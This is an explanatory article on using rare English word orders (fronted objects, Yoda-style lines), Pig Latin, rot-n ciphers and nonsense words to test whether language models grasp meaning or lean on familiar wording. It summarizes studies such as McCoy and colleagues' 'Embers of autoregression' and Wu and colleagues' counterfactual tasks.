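# Rare sentence structures and simple ciphers as tests of language model understanding

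## What are these tests, and what do they ask a model to do?

A language model is a computer system that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. One group of tests for them takes a meaning that is easy to express, such as who thanked whom, and puts it in a form that is rare in ordinary writing. The form may be a sentence with its object at the front, a line in the style of Yoda from the *Star Wars* films, the spoken game Pig Latin, a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet, or prose in which nonsense words replace the nouns and verbs. A system that understands the meaning or applies the rule should do almost as well with the unusual form, while one that relies on familiar wording should do noticeably worse.

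### Prediction, tokens and training text

Given the words "I wrote a", a model should assign a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Embers of autoregression*, where they also describe how a model is trained. The model receives a passage and predicts the next word at each position. The training program then compares each prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that the same word would get a higher probability next time. To write text, the model produces a probability for every possible next word, the software picks one and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats.

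"Word" is a simplification, because models read and write tokens. A token is often a whole word or part of one and seldom a single letter, which matters for any task about spelling.

A model's training distribution is the range of text it learned from and how often each kind occurs. Most models learn mainly from internet text, which gives them incidental practice at many tasks. Predicting what follows "In summary", for instance, is practice in summarizing. Text is out-of-distribution when it is rare or absent in the training text, and this is a matter of degree. Hardly any text is in cipher, for example, but some ciphers are much rarer than others.

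Researchers often vary two quantities in these tests, output probability and task frequency. Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as ordinary text, regardless of the question. For example, McCoy and colleagues compare a likely sentence, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", with an unlikely one, "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Either could be the hidden message in a cipher. Task frequency is how often the training text contains examples of the task, such as decoding a particular cipher.

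### One sentence in six forms

Either of the two people in the table's sentence might thank the other, so general knowledge doesn't help work out who thanks whom.

| Form | Sentence | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical order | The nurse has thanked the pilot. | (starting point) | (starting point) |
| Object-fronted | The pilot, the nurse has thanked. | The words, their spelling, who thanked whom | The place of the object, and the emphasis |
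| Yoda-style | Thanked the pilot, the nurse has. | The words, their spelling, who thanked whom | The main verb and its object come first, and "has" comes last |
| Pig Latin | Ethay ursenay ashay ankedthay ethay ilotpay. | Word order, meaning, the original letters | The order of letters in each word, plus an added "ay" |
| Rot-13 | Gur ahefr unf gunaxrq gur cvybg. | Word order, word lengths, meaning | Every letter |
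| Jabberwockified | The norp has blicked the dasker. | Word order, grammar, the small function words | The content words, and most of the meaning with them |

Canonical word order is a language's default word order, which in English is subject, verb, object (SVO). The object-fronted and Yoda-style versions change only this order and leave every word readable.

Pig Latin changes each word but keeps the word order. The speaker moves the opening consonants to the end of the word and adds "ay", so "nurse" becomes "ursenay". In the version that McCoy and colleagues used, words that begin with a vowel only add the ending. The encoding is not quite reversible, because "has" and "ash" both become "ashay" and a reader has to tell them apart from context.

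A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one *n* places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. If A is 0 and Z is 25, a letter *x* becomes (*x* + *n*) mod 26, and subtracting *n* reverses the change. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". There are 25 such ciphers, named by the size of the shift from rot-1 to rot-25. The most common online is rot-13, which members of puzzle forums use to post hints that nobody will read by accident. Since 13 is half of 26, applying it twice restores the original. Rot-12 is no more complicated, but it was more than a hundred times rarer in McCoy and colleagues' count of internet text, so the pair is useful for studying the effect of task frequency.

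Jabberwockified text is named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Unlike a cipher, it has no rule for turning "blicked" back into "thanked". The grammar remains, so a reader can still tell that a single norp did something to the dasker and that the action is finished.

### Fronted objects, Yoda's lines and scrambled words

These are easy to lump together as "strange word order", and a test result means something different for each.

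Under certain conditions, English speakers put the object first, which linguists call object fronting or topicalization. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) gives the example "The bagel, I liked". No object follows "liked", so the reader takes the phrase at the front as the object. Common sense would lead to the same reading, since bagels can't like people. In "Him she trusts", the pronouns show who trusts whom, since "him" cannot be a subject. "The pilot, the nurse has thanked" has neither clue, so the reader must rely on word order. Two noun phrases come before the verb and none after it, and the one nearer the verb is the subject.

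Boguraev and colleagues automatically searched 16,622 sentences of English web text and found six topicalizations, about one in every 2,800 sentences. The same search found 504 restrictive relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked"), a related construction that sounds ordinary. Because six is a small count and automatic searches make mistakes, the rate for topicalization is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

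Examples from speech show more clearly what fronting is for. Mittendorfer (2024), in *The pragmatics, word order and prosody of preposing constructions*, found 43 fronted phrases in the British part of the International Corpus of English, 37 of them noun phrases, though not all of those were objects. In one exchange a speaker says that a firm called Ferndale had got in touch, and the other replies, "Well, Ferndale I wrote to." The fronted name links the reply to the previous remark. In another, someone whose age is in doubt says "Sixty-seven I was born", and the fronted phrase gives the new information. In both cases the listener already has a set of possibilities in mind, firms in the first and years in the second, and the fronted phrase picks out one of them. A test sentence that stands alone lacks this context, so it may seem odd to a reader even when it is grammatical.

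Yoda's word order is less consistent than it seems. Levshina (2019), in *Universal Dependencies in a galaxy far, far away…*, examined the scripts of five films and found that he usually puts the object, another complement or the non-finite part of the verb first, then the subject, then the finite verb or auxiliary. "Save them, we must" and "Hard to see, the dark side is" both fit this pattern. But of 87 main clauses with both a subject and an object, 54 put the object first and 33 the subject. His word order also became less standard over time, with a quarter of his words out of their standard English order in his first film, *The Empire Strikes Back*, and two thirds in *Revenge of the Sith*, made a quarter of a century later. Several screenwriters wrote his lines, as the linguist James Harbeck points out in The Week's *Why so strangely Yoda speaks*, and English-speaking audiences had to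 understand them.

Some of Yoda's lines are standard English in form. "The outlying systems, you must sweep" has the same structure as "The bagel, I liked". But nobody would say "Heard from no one, have we" as a plain statement, or "Master Kenobi, our spies contact, you must". Geoffrey Pullum, who wrote about Yoda's syntax on the linguists' blog Language Log in 2005, thought of him as a speaker of SVO English who favors special constructions. Linguistrix's *orders when pizza yoda* (2013) says Yoda overuses constructions that other speakers keep for particular contexts. Levshina similarly notes that ordinary object-first sentences are emphatic, while Yoda's are not. Language Log's *Hawaiian-style predicate inversion, Yoda uses* (2017) calls his syntax a mixture of inversions applied inconsistently.

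So "Yoda-style" does not name one rule, and anyone who builds a test from it has to pick one. The style is also less rare in training data than a linguist's description might suggest. Imitating Yoda is a popular joke, as the titles of those blog posts show, so the web text used to train a model probably contains far more imitation Yoda than there is Yoda dialogue in the films.

Randomly shuffling a sentence's words destroys the information about who did what, which fronting keeps. "Has pilot the thanked nurse the" could be a shuffle of "The nurse has thanked the pilot" or of "The pilot has thanked the nurse", and the shuffled words don't show which. A model that answers with the first is guessing, even if its answer looks sensible. Ungrammatical text can still keep this information. "Pilot the thanked has nurse the" is just as ungrammatical, but it is "The nurse has thanked the pilot" in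 reverse, so anyone who knows that can recover the original exactly.

### Languages in which fronting is ordinary

"The pilot, the nurse has thanked" sounds odd largely because of how English works. Norwegian, Swedish and Danish speakers move all sorts of phrases to the front of a sentence. Norwegian SciTech News' *Scandinavians' little linguistic hat trick* gives the example "Den kaka har han ikke spist", which translates easily as "That cake, he hasn't eaten". It also gives "Kaker lurer han på om Kari lager", which Norwegians find unremarkable but which doesn't translate easily, since word for word it is "Cakes wonders he if Kari is making". But the linguist Dave Kush, who tests such sentences on native speakers, has found that they reject some fronted phrases.

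Russian often uses noun endings to show what English shows by word position. "Maria čitaet knigu" and "Knigu čitaet Maria" both mean that Maria is reading a book, because the ending of "knigu" marks the book as the object. Shabaeva, Bailyn and Rambow (2026), in *LLMs Out-of-the Box Do Not Generate Context-Appropriate Word Order in Russian*, counted the orders in a corpus of dialogue from 20 film scripts. SVO accounted for 72.8% of the clauses, subject-object-verb for 17.8%, object-subject-verb (OSV) for 4.6% and object-verb-subject (OVS) for 3.2%, so roughly one clause in thirteen began with its object. This isn't directly comparable to the English figure, which counts all sentences and not just those with a subject, verb and object. The scripts are also translations, which may have kept some of the word order of the originals, but the gap between the Russian and English figures is far too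 wide for these details to explain.

Few languages put the object first by default. *A Survey of Word Reordering in Statistical Machine Translation* (2015) reproduces a sample of 1,377 languages in which 11 have object-verb-subject (OVS) as their main order and 4 have object-subject-verb (OSV). But *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages* (2023) points out that speakers of many languages with a dominant order also produce the other five. A model trained on Russian or Norwegian alongside English has therefore seen plenty of sentences that begin with an object, though not many in English.

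### What a tester can ask for

A tester might show a model the sentence "The pilot, the nurse has thanked" and ask who thanked whom, or ask it to rewrite the sentence in ordinary English. The tester could also ask it to turn an ordinary sentence into a fronted one, a Yoda line or a line of rot-13. Another task is to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English, which can be tested without asking a question. Boguraev and colleagues gave models openings such as "Actually, the boy the man liked" and looked at the probabilities for what came next. A model that has learned the construction should assign a high probability to a full stop there, and to an object after "Actually, the man liked".

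Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another. McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a probable English sentence, but encoded 21% of such sentences correctly. Rot-13 swaps the same pairs of letters in both directions, but the model has to write ordinary English when decoding and gibberish when encoding.

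Errors in production can also be harder to notice. Shabaeva and colleagues gave models the preceding lines of a Russian script along with a subject, a verb and an object, and asked for the next sentence. The translated scripts used subject-verb-object (SVO) order in 74% of these places. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, used it in 90.1% and any other order in 0.5%; the rest of its answers were unusable. The prompt instructed models to prefer SVO unless the context called for another order, which must explain some of this. But showing the model four examples, each with a different order, raised its use of SVO to 95.5%. Further training on the corpus lowered it to 71.7%, close to the figure for the scripts. The trained model matched the script's own order in 73.6% of cases, about the same as if it had always answered with SVO. The study did not test whether GPT-4o-mini can read an object-first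 Russian sentence.

The score a model could get by guessing also differs between tasks. A question like "Who thanked whom?" has two plausible answers, so guessing would get half the questions right, and a score of 60% is weak evidence of understanding. Guessing would almost never restore a rot-13 sentence letter for letter, so a model that restores 60% of them can't be doing it by luck.

The tester also chooses how much working to allow. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer; for a cipher, it might go through the message one letter at a time. McCoy and colleagues mostly had their models answer straight away, though they acknowledged that written steps can raise accuracy substantially. They were comparing easier cases with harder ones, not seeking the best possible score. Reasoning models are language models that first learn to predict text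 and are then trained, mostly by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. A reasoning model's score on a cipher can differ from that of GPT-4 answering at once because the reasoning model could write out intermediate steps.

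## Why might a rare sentence or a simple cipher reveal more than ordinary text?

A model that reads "The nurse has thanked the pilot" and answers that the nurse did the thanking may have worked out the grammar. Or it may have picked the first person mentioned, who in an English sentence is usually the one acting. The answer is right either way, so a tester learns little from it. The argument for testing with unusual forms goes like this:

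1. A correct answer on ordinary text can come from grasping the meaning (or applying the rule) or from familiar wording.
2. An unfamiliar form pulls the two apart.
3. The pattern of success and failure therefore shows which of them a model used.

### Right answers from familiar wording

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, point out that plausible text looks the same whether a model produced it from a prompt's meaning or from superficial patterns of wording. They suspect this keeps many benchmarks from measuring what their makers intend.

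In *Embers of Autoregression*, the longer first version of their 2024 paper, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32. It got 33% right. When asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which is no harder, it got none right. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web has many pairs of numbers that fit it. GPT-4 also did better when the prompt mentioned temperature, although the prompt already spelled out the calculation. This second comparison used only numbers above 500 that were not multiples of ten, to make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorized the answers. Even so, McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4 had a general procedure that was easier to use in a familiar setting or a very large store of memorized temperatures.

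To find out whether a model can decode rot-13, most people would encode some sentences from news articles and count the correct answers. Nearly all of those sentences would be probable English, so a model that understands the cipher poorly could still do well by guessing what people are likely to write. McCoy and colleagues note that a tester might think to check punctuation, or letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet, but probably wouldn't think to vary how likely the message is.

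### Making the two disagree

A rare sentence is a better test when common sense suggests the wrong meaning. In "The dog, the man has bitten", the grammar shows that the man did the biting, but a reader guessing from familiar events would say the dog did. "The bagel, I liked" is a weaker test because a reader can understand it through common sense alone.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks that kept the reasoning the same but changed the conditions. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, for example, 35 + 46 is 81. In base 9, where the digits stop at 8, it is 82. A model with a general method for addition should do about as well in either base, while one that has mostly memorized base-10 sums should do worse in base 9 and may well answer 81. The four models they tested, including GPT-4, did consistently worse under the changed conditions, and on the addition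 task some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Wu and colleagues accept that a model does best on what it has seen most, but argue that a system that had learned addition itself wouldn't need much practice in base 9. They also found that the models mostly beat chance under the changed conditions, and that the models that did better on the ordinary versions tended to do better on the altered ones. They concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The third step of the argument is therefore too simple as it stands, since a model can reason and recite at once.

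McCoy and colleagues used a cipher to create a sharper conflict between likely wording and the correct answer. They took probable sentences and replaced one word in each with an unlikely but grammatical word no more than two letter edits away. "Well, if they don't come, so be it" became "Well, if they don't code, so be it." They then encoded the altered sentences in rot-13 and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. A model that relies on familiar wording should put the ordinary word back. Both models produced the ordinary sentence more often than the correct one. For example, when the message was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

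### How a likely word can beat the right one

McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory. Treat the model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) ÷ P(input)

P(input) is the same for every candidate output, so it can't affect which one wins. The model therefore needs the output with the largest value of

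P(input | output) × P(output)

P(input | output) is the likelihood. For a cipher, it is the probability of seeing this coded text if the candidate were the true message. P(output) is the prior, or output probability, and doesn't depend on the code.

Rot-13 gives each message exactly one encoding, so a model that understood the cipher perfectly would assign a likelihood of 1 to the right message and 0 to every other. Any prior multiplied by 0 is 0, so the model would choose the right message however unusual it was. But neural networks seldom produce probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and once a wrong message has a likelihood even slightly above 0, its prior affects the result.

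In rot-13, "chanted" is "punagrq" and "changed" is "punatrq", so the choice depends on one letter. This table shows the arithmetic with invented numbers, not measurements from GPT-4. In it, "changed" is set to be 50 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence.

| Grasp of the cipher | Likelihood of "chanted" | Likelihood of "changed" | Likelihood × prior ("chanted" : "changed") | Final probability of "chanted" |
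|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 : 0 | 100% |
| Slightly noisy | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 : 0.05 | about 95% |
| Very noisy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 : 20 | about 3% |

In the bottom row, "chanted" gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and "changed" gets 0.4 × 50 = 20, so the right word has 0.6 out of 20.6. The model would write "changed" even though the evidence from the letters still favors "chanted". For the model to choose "chanted" at these odds, the likelihood of "chanted" would have to be more than 50 times that of "changed". A model that has learned a fair amount about the cipher can therefore still make this kind of mistake.

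This error also has a simpler explanation. Rot-13 turns T into G, so a model that copied that one letter without decoding it would also write "changed". Copying a letter doesn't explain McCoy and colleagues' other examples, in which GPT-4 wrote "own" for "owl", "others" for "otters" and "big" for "beige". In each of these, the wrong word is more likely than the right one.

McCoy and colleagues analyze the problem a model has to solve, and predict that the model will behave roughly as if it multiplied a likelihood by a prior. They do not claim that GPT-4 actually does this calculation. They also note that the tendency to behave this way can be useful, since it lets a model correct a typing error without being asked.

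### Three predictions

Output probability should matter whenever a model is unsure of the answer, because the prior then helps to decide. In the 2024 paper, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 sentences with their words in reverse order and asked it to restore them. It succeeded 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. If the likelihood favors no candidate, only the prior is left, and the model should produce a probable answer whatever the input. This seems to happen with the rarer ciphers. Given a rot-10 message about a university professor who had won awards for journalism and literature, GPT-4 answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

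Task frequency should matter because a model that has seen few examples of a task will have a noisier likelihood. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. Alphabetical order is mentioned in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. To test whether sorting backwards is harder in itself, they also had GPT-4 sort numbers, because web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, which suggests that the direction was not the problem.

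Input probability, or how likely the text in the question is, should have a weaker effect. Neural networks usually handle new examples of a familiar kind, so a rare input lowers accuracy only when the answer depends on having seen that exact input before. Birthdays are one such case, because a person's name doesn't reveal the date. GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of those mentioned least often. But input probability made no significant difference when GPT-4 had to reverse sentences or put them into Pig Latin.

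Some errors can't be explained by how common a word is in English. When decoding a rot-2 message, GPT-4 wrote "decryption" instead of "decision", even though "decision" is a much more common word. The prompt mentioned ciphers and decoding, which seems to have affected the answer. So the relevant prior is probably how likely a word is given the prompt, which can differ a good deal from how common it is in English overall.

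### The teleological approach

McCoy and colleagues based their predictions on the problem language models are trained to solve. Their "teleological approach" considers the training task (predicting the next word), the training distribution (mostly internet text) and the architecture (a neural network), without requiring them to examine a model's internal workings. Biologists reason in a similar way. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and must find them again, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on buried food. People have back trouble partly because their body plan evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, a system that developed to predict text may have odd weaknesses when someone uses it to decode ciphers.

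The evidence doesn't show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues say that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is, and that any system that learns statistically would be sensitive to how often it has seen a task. They also left out the later training stage in which developers teach models to follow instructions, because it is much shorter.

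That omission became harder to defend once developers began training models extensively to reason. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, a follow-up on OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) say that a complete analysis has to consider every kind of training a system has had. On that view, o1 should do well on step-by-step tasks such as ciphers because its developers trained it to reason, but it should keep some preference for probable text because they probably also trained it to predict text.

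McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that any are impossible. Plain prompts were therefore enough for their purpose, as long as they prompted the easier and harder cases in the same way. A model that decodes every cipher perfectly by running a computer program doesn't contradict their claims, since nobody expects a program's accuracy to depend on how likely the message is.

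It would count against the theory if models made many mistakes and made them just as often on common tasks and probable answers as on rare tasks and improbable answers. The theory is harder to test when a model makes almost no mistakes, so McCoy and colleagues also counted the tokens in o1's hidden chain of thought. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, the common version of the task, it scored 100%. When it had to use the second letter, it scored 99.9% but produced far more tokens, so the rarer task still seems to have been harder for it.

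### What is unfamiliar to a model that has read the web?

Pig Latin, rot-13 and jokes about Yoda are all over the internet, and current models have probably seen thousands of examples of each. None of them is out-of-distribution in the sense of being absent from the training text. What is unfamiliar may be something narrower:

- **The sentence.** A model may know rot-13 well and never have seen this message in it.
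- **The combination.** Every word in "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" is common, but the sequence is extremely improbable.
- **The rule.** Few web pages contain rot-12, and before 2023 presumably none contained Boar Etruscan, a version of Pig Latin that McCoy and colleagues invented. It adds "uv" where Pig Latin adds "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv".

Even an invented rule may be close to something familiar. Boar Etruscan differs from Pig Latin by two letters, so a model that has learned to move consonants in Pig Latin can reuse most of the procedure. This makes Boar Etruscan more useful for testing whether a model can carry a skill over to a slightly different case than for testing how it handles something completely new.

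The simplest way around the problem is to compare a common variant with a rare one. The rare variant only has to be less frequent in the training text, not absent from it. Wu and colleagues found that models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Nine and eleven are closer to ten, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so frequency seems to have mattered more than similarity to base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how often the models met any of the altered conditions in training. If some were more common than they assumed, the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions is larger than they measured.

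Searching training text can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues counted examples in public collections of web text, which are imperfect substitutes. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 did better on rot-1 and rot-3 than on rot-13, although rot-13 was the most common of the three in the collection they searched. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, with fewer forum posts and more explanations of how ciphers work. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

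Zimmerman and colleagues checked that their invented rules were new by searching eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. The collections included those behind OLMo, an open model that was one of the five they tested. Only one string turned up, between one and four times in some of the collections, and in unrelated contexts. This is good evidence that the models had not seen the answers, though they may have seen something similar. Once researchers publish a new rule online, developers may include it in the next model's training text, and it would no longer be new to that model.

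### When failure comes from something else

A model may understand a task and still fail it because it lacks some other skill. Spelling is an obvious candidate, since models read tokens and most of these tests involve letters. To check this, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 spelled 99.9%. So the models could identify the letters in a word, but that is easier than changing all the letters in a sentence at once.

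Psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity to do something under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well someone does on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam on a subject they know. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers readily accept that a model can succeed without competence, but too rarely consider that it can fail despite having it. Possible causes include an irrelevant demand in the task, too little room to work through the problem, and interference between two methods the model has learned. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds more mundane causes, such as the prompt's format and how the text is split into tokens.

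Their main example is close to the cipher tests. Webb and colleagues had found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell then gave models the same kind of puzzle with a scrambled alphabet. Scores fell, and Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting places along an unfamiliar list, which models do badly unless they can run code. People also have to keep track of places, but they can look back at the list.

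The comparison between rot-12 and rot-13 is open to a similar reply. Both need the same spelling, so poor spelling can't explain a gap between them, but counting might. A model could have memorized the letter pairs for rot-13 from forum posts and have to count through the alphabet for rot-12. If so, its failure on rot-12 shows that it has no general method for shifting letters in a single step. That is enough to support McCoy and colleagues' claim, but it doesn't show that the model fails to understand the instruction "shift each letter by 12".

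A tester can check whether a model understood an instruction by asking an easier question that depends on the same instruction. Wu and colleagues did this for each of their tasks. Before concluding that a model couldn't add in base 9, for example, they asked it which number comes after a given one. A model that knows that 10 follows 8 in base 9 has understood at least that much about the base. GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the main tasks. For rot-12, the equivalent question is which letter comes 12 places after C.

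The altered task may still be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has one more digit than base 10. In another of their tasks, models had to name a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. GPT-4's equal scores on sorting numbers in ascending and descending order are therefore useful, because comparing them is a direct test of whether reversing the order is difficult when both orders are common.

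### When success comes from practice

A model that writes good Pig Latin may have learned a rule, or it may have seen "ogfray" many times. Since more Pig Latin can't distinguish these explanations, a better test is to give the model only a description of a new rule and ask for output it can't have copied. Zimmerman and colleagues did this with languages they invented. They gave the models no sample outputs and avoided tasks that depend on counting, since a person can be fluent in a language and bad at arithmetic.

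If familiar wording would lead a model to the wrong answer but it gives the right one, they take this as proof that the model used something other than familiar wording at least once. They can conclude less from a failure because they looked only at the models' outputs. The model may have no representation of the rule, or it may have one but be unable to produce the strange text that the rule requires.

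## Can models tell who did what to whom when the word order is unusual?

Strong models from GPT-4 onwards can usually tell who did what to whom in short sentences with unusual word order. They make more mistakes when clauses are nested inside one another, and in those sentences the plausibility of the event starts to affect their answers. But nearly all of this evidence comes from constructions other than fronting. A limited search found no study that tested the models of 2026 on object-fronted English sentences, and the closest studies don't use Yoda's word order either.

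### What a sound test needs

"The ball the boy kicked" is a poor test item for two reasons. As with "The bagel, I liked", a model can answer from common sense alone. The words can also be read as a noun with a relative clause, as in "The ball the boy kicked went over the fence", and the boy still does the kicking. A model would therefore give the same answer to "Who kicked what?" whether it recognized a fronted object or read the words as the start of an unfinished sentence. Relative clauses are also far more common than fronted objects, so the second reading is the more familiar one. A comma after "ball" makes the fronted reading more likely. Asking the model to paraphrase the words in ordinary English would show whether it read them as a complete sentence.

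To control for plausibility, a tester can use a 2 × 2 design that combines two word orders with plausible and implausible events. The table shows how three imaginary readers would score on the question "Who or what did the chopping?" The first always picks the first noun, the second picks whichever noun makes more sense, and the third parses the sentence (works out its grammar).

| Sentence | Order | Event | First noun | Plausibility | Parsing |
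|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chef has chopped the onion. | Canonical | Plausible | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The onion has chopped the chef. | Canonical | Implausible | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The onion, the chef has chopped. | Fronted | Plausible | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The chef, the onion has chopped. | Fronted | Implausible | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most ordinary sentences belong in the top row, where all three readers answer correctly. Both shortcuts fail in the bottom row, so a high score there is the best single piece of evidence that a model is parsing the sentence.

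Readers may mix methods, and the design can roughly estimate the mix. Suppose a reader parses a share *p* of the sentences and goes by plausibility on the rest. It will get all of the plausible sentences right and a share *p* of the implausible ones, so the gap in accuracy is 1 − *p*. A gap of 20 points would mean the reader relied on plausibility about a fifth of the time. The gap between canonical and fronted sentences measures reliance on the first noun in the same way.

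A reader could get all four sentences right by always picking the last noun before the verb as the doer. "The onion, the chef with the beard has chopped" rules out this shortcut, because that noun is now "beard". A reader may also take an onion chopping a chef for a mistake and silently correct it. Adding sentences in which either role is plausible, such as "The pilot, the nurse has thanked", provides items that readers have no reason to correct. If the questions call for yes or no, each answer should be right half the time, because otherwise a model that tends to answer "no" could appear to understand.

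### English rearranged, in 2023

Besides changing the number base in arithmetic, Wu and colleagues changed the word order of English sentences. They took 100 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that linguists have annotated for grammar, and moved the whole subject and the whole object around the verb to produce the five other possible orders. Phrases such as "after about 250 years" stayed where they were. The prompt explained the new order and asked for the sentence's main verb and main subject, one word each. These are the scores when the models answered straight away:

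| Order | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1.3 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVO (ordinary English) | 88% | 72% | 55% | 40% |
| SOV | 63% | 51% | 58% | 22% |
| VSO | 66% | 60% | 65% | 48% |
| VOS | 63% | 39% | 62% | 28% |
| OVS | 68% | 41% | 59% | 37% |
| OSV | 68% | 64% | 56% | 23% |

GPT-4 scored 20 points lower on object-subject-verb order (OSV), the order of a sentence with a fronted object, than on ordinary English. It did no better on SOV or VSO, where the object doesn't come first, so its difficulty was with rearranged sentences in general. Claude scored about the same on every order, but poorly, finding the subject and verb of an ordinary English sentence only 55% of the time.

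When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, the gap between its scores on SVO and OSV sentences shrank from 20 points to 8, mostly because its score on ordinary English fell from 88% to 76%.

Wu and colleagues checked that the models had understood the instructions with a side task that is more relevant to who did what to whom. They made up 100 three-word sentences such as "anna saw john", changed the word order, and asked for the ordinary English version. Either person could have seen the other, so the models couldn't rely on plausibility. GPT-4 restored 94% of the OSV sentences when it answered immediately and all of them when it wrote out its steps. Its lower score on the main task is therefore probably due more to difficulty applying an unfamiliar rule to long sentences than to misunderstanding the rule.

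The weaker models made errors that look like the first-noun shortcut. In OVS order, "anna saw john" means that John saw Anna, but it looks like a normal English sentence. GPT-3.5 restored 61% of these sentences when it answered at once but only 5% when it wrote out steps, and Claude's score fell from 99% to 8%. Wu and colleagues report that both models often just copied the sentence. PaLM-2, a Google model, restored only 7% of the SOV sentences. Guessing who saw whom would have given 50%, so PaLM-2 was consistently swapping the two people.

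None of this quite tests fronting, because a program moved the phrases, the sentences had no context that called for emphasis, and the prompt described the word order in advance. The models are also more than three years old.

### Shuffled words and swapped roles

Before these experiments, several studies had suggested that language models hardly used word order. Many of them relied on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) took models that were good at this task and shuffled both sentences so that no word kept its place. One pair was "Boats in daily use lie within feet of the fashionable bars and restaurants" and "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." When the first sentence was shuffled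 to begin "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in", RoBERTa, a Facebook model, still answered that it implied the second.

Sinha and colleagues argue that a model that had learned syntax should either treat such text as meaningless and choose "neither", or have to guess. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair in a standard test set. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one shuffled version, although it got only 90.6% of the unshuffled pairs right.

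The 98.7% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a program that chose one of the three answers at random would score 100% on this measure. Its probability of being wrong on all 100 versions is (2/3)^100, which is practically zero. Better evidence for the finding is that the probabilities the models assigned to the answers differed significantly from an even split, so the models were not guessing. Sinha and colleagues found the same insensitivity to word order in Mandarin Chinese and in models with older designs.

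It is still unclear how much this shows about syntax. The words "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants" are nearly enough to settle the boat example, so a model may not need word order there. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) made this argument and looked for cases in which order did matter to BERT and GPT-2, two early language models from Google and OpenAI.

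These models process text in layers. Each layer turns every word into a list of numbers that reflects more of the word's context than the layer before. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a small classifier for each layer, called a probe, to tell from a noun's numbers whether it was a subject or an object. They trained the probes on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences, then tested them on sentences with the subject and object swapped, so that "The chef chopped the onion" became "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so only word order can distinguish them.

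The probes did well at every layer on nouns in typical roles, because a noun like "chef" is a likely subject in any sentence. On nouns in untypical roles, they did badly in the early layers and well in the later ones. An average over all nouns would have hidden this difference, since typical cases are much more common. The probes also classified both versions of the swapped pairs accurately in the later layers.

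The probes might have learned only that subjects come early in a sentence. To check, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested probes on scrambled sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Early words stayed near the start, but accuracy on untypical nouns dropped almost to chance. So the probes weren't relying only on rough position, but they could still have relied on which noun was next to the verb, because the scrambling disturbs that too. Also, a model may not use the information a probe finds in it when answering a question.

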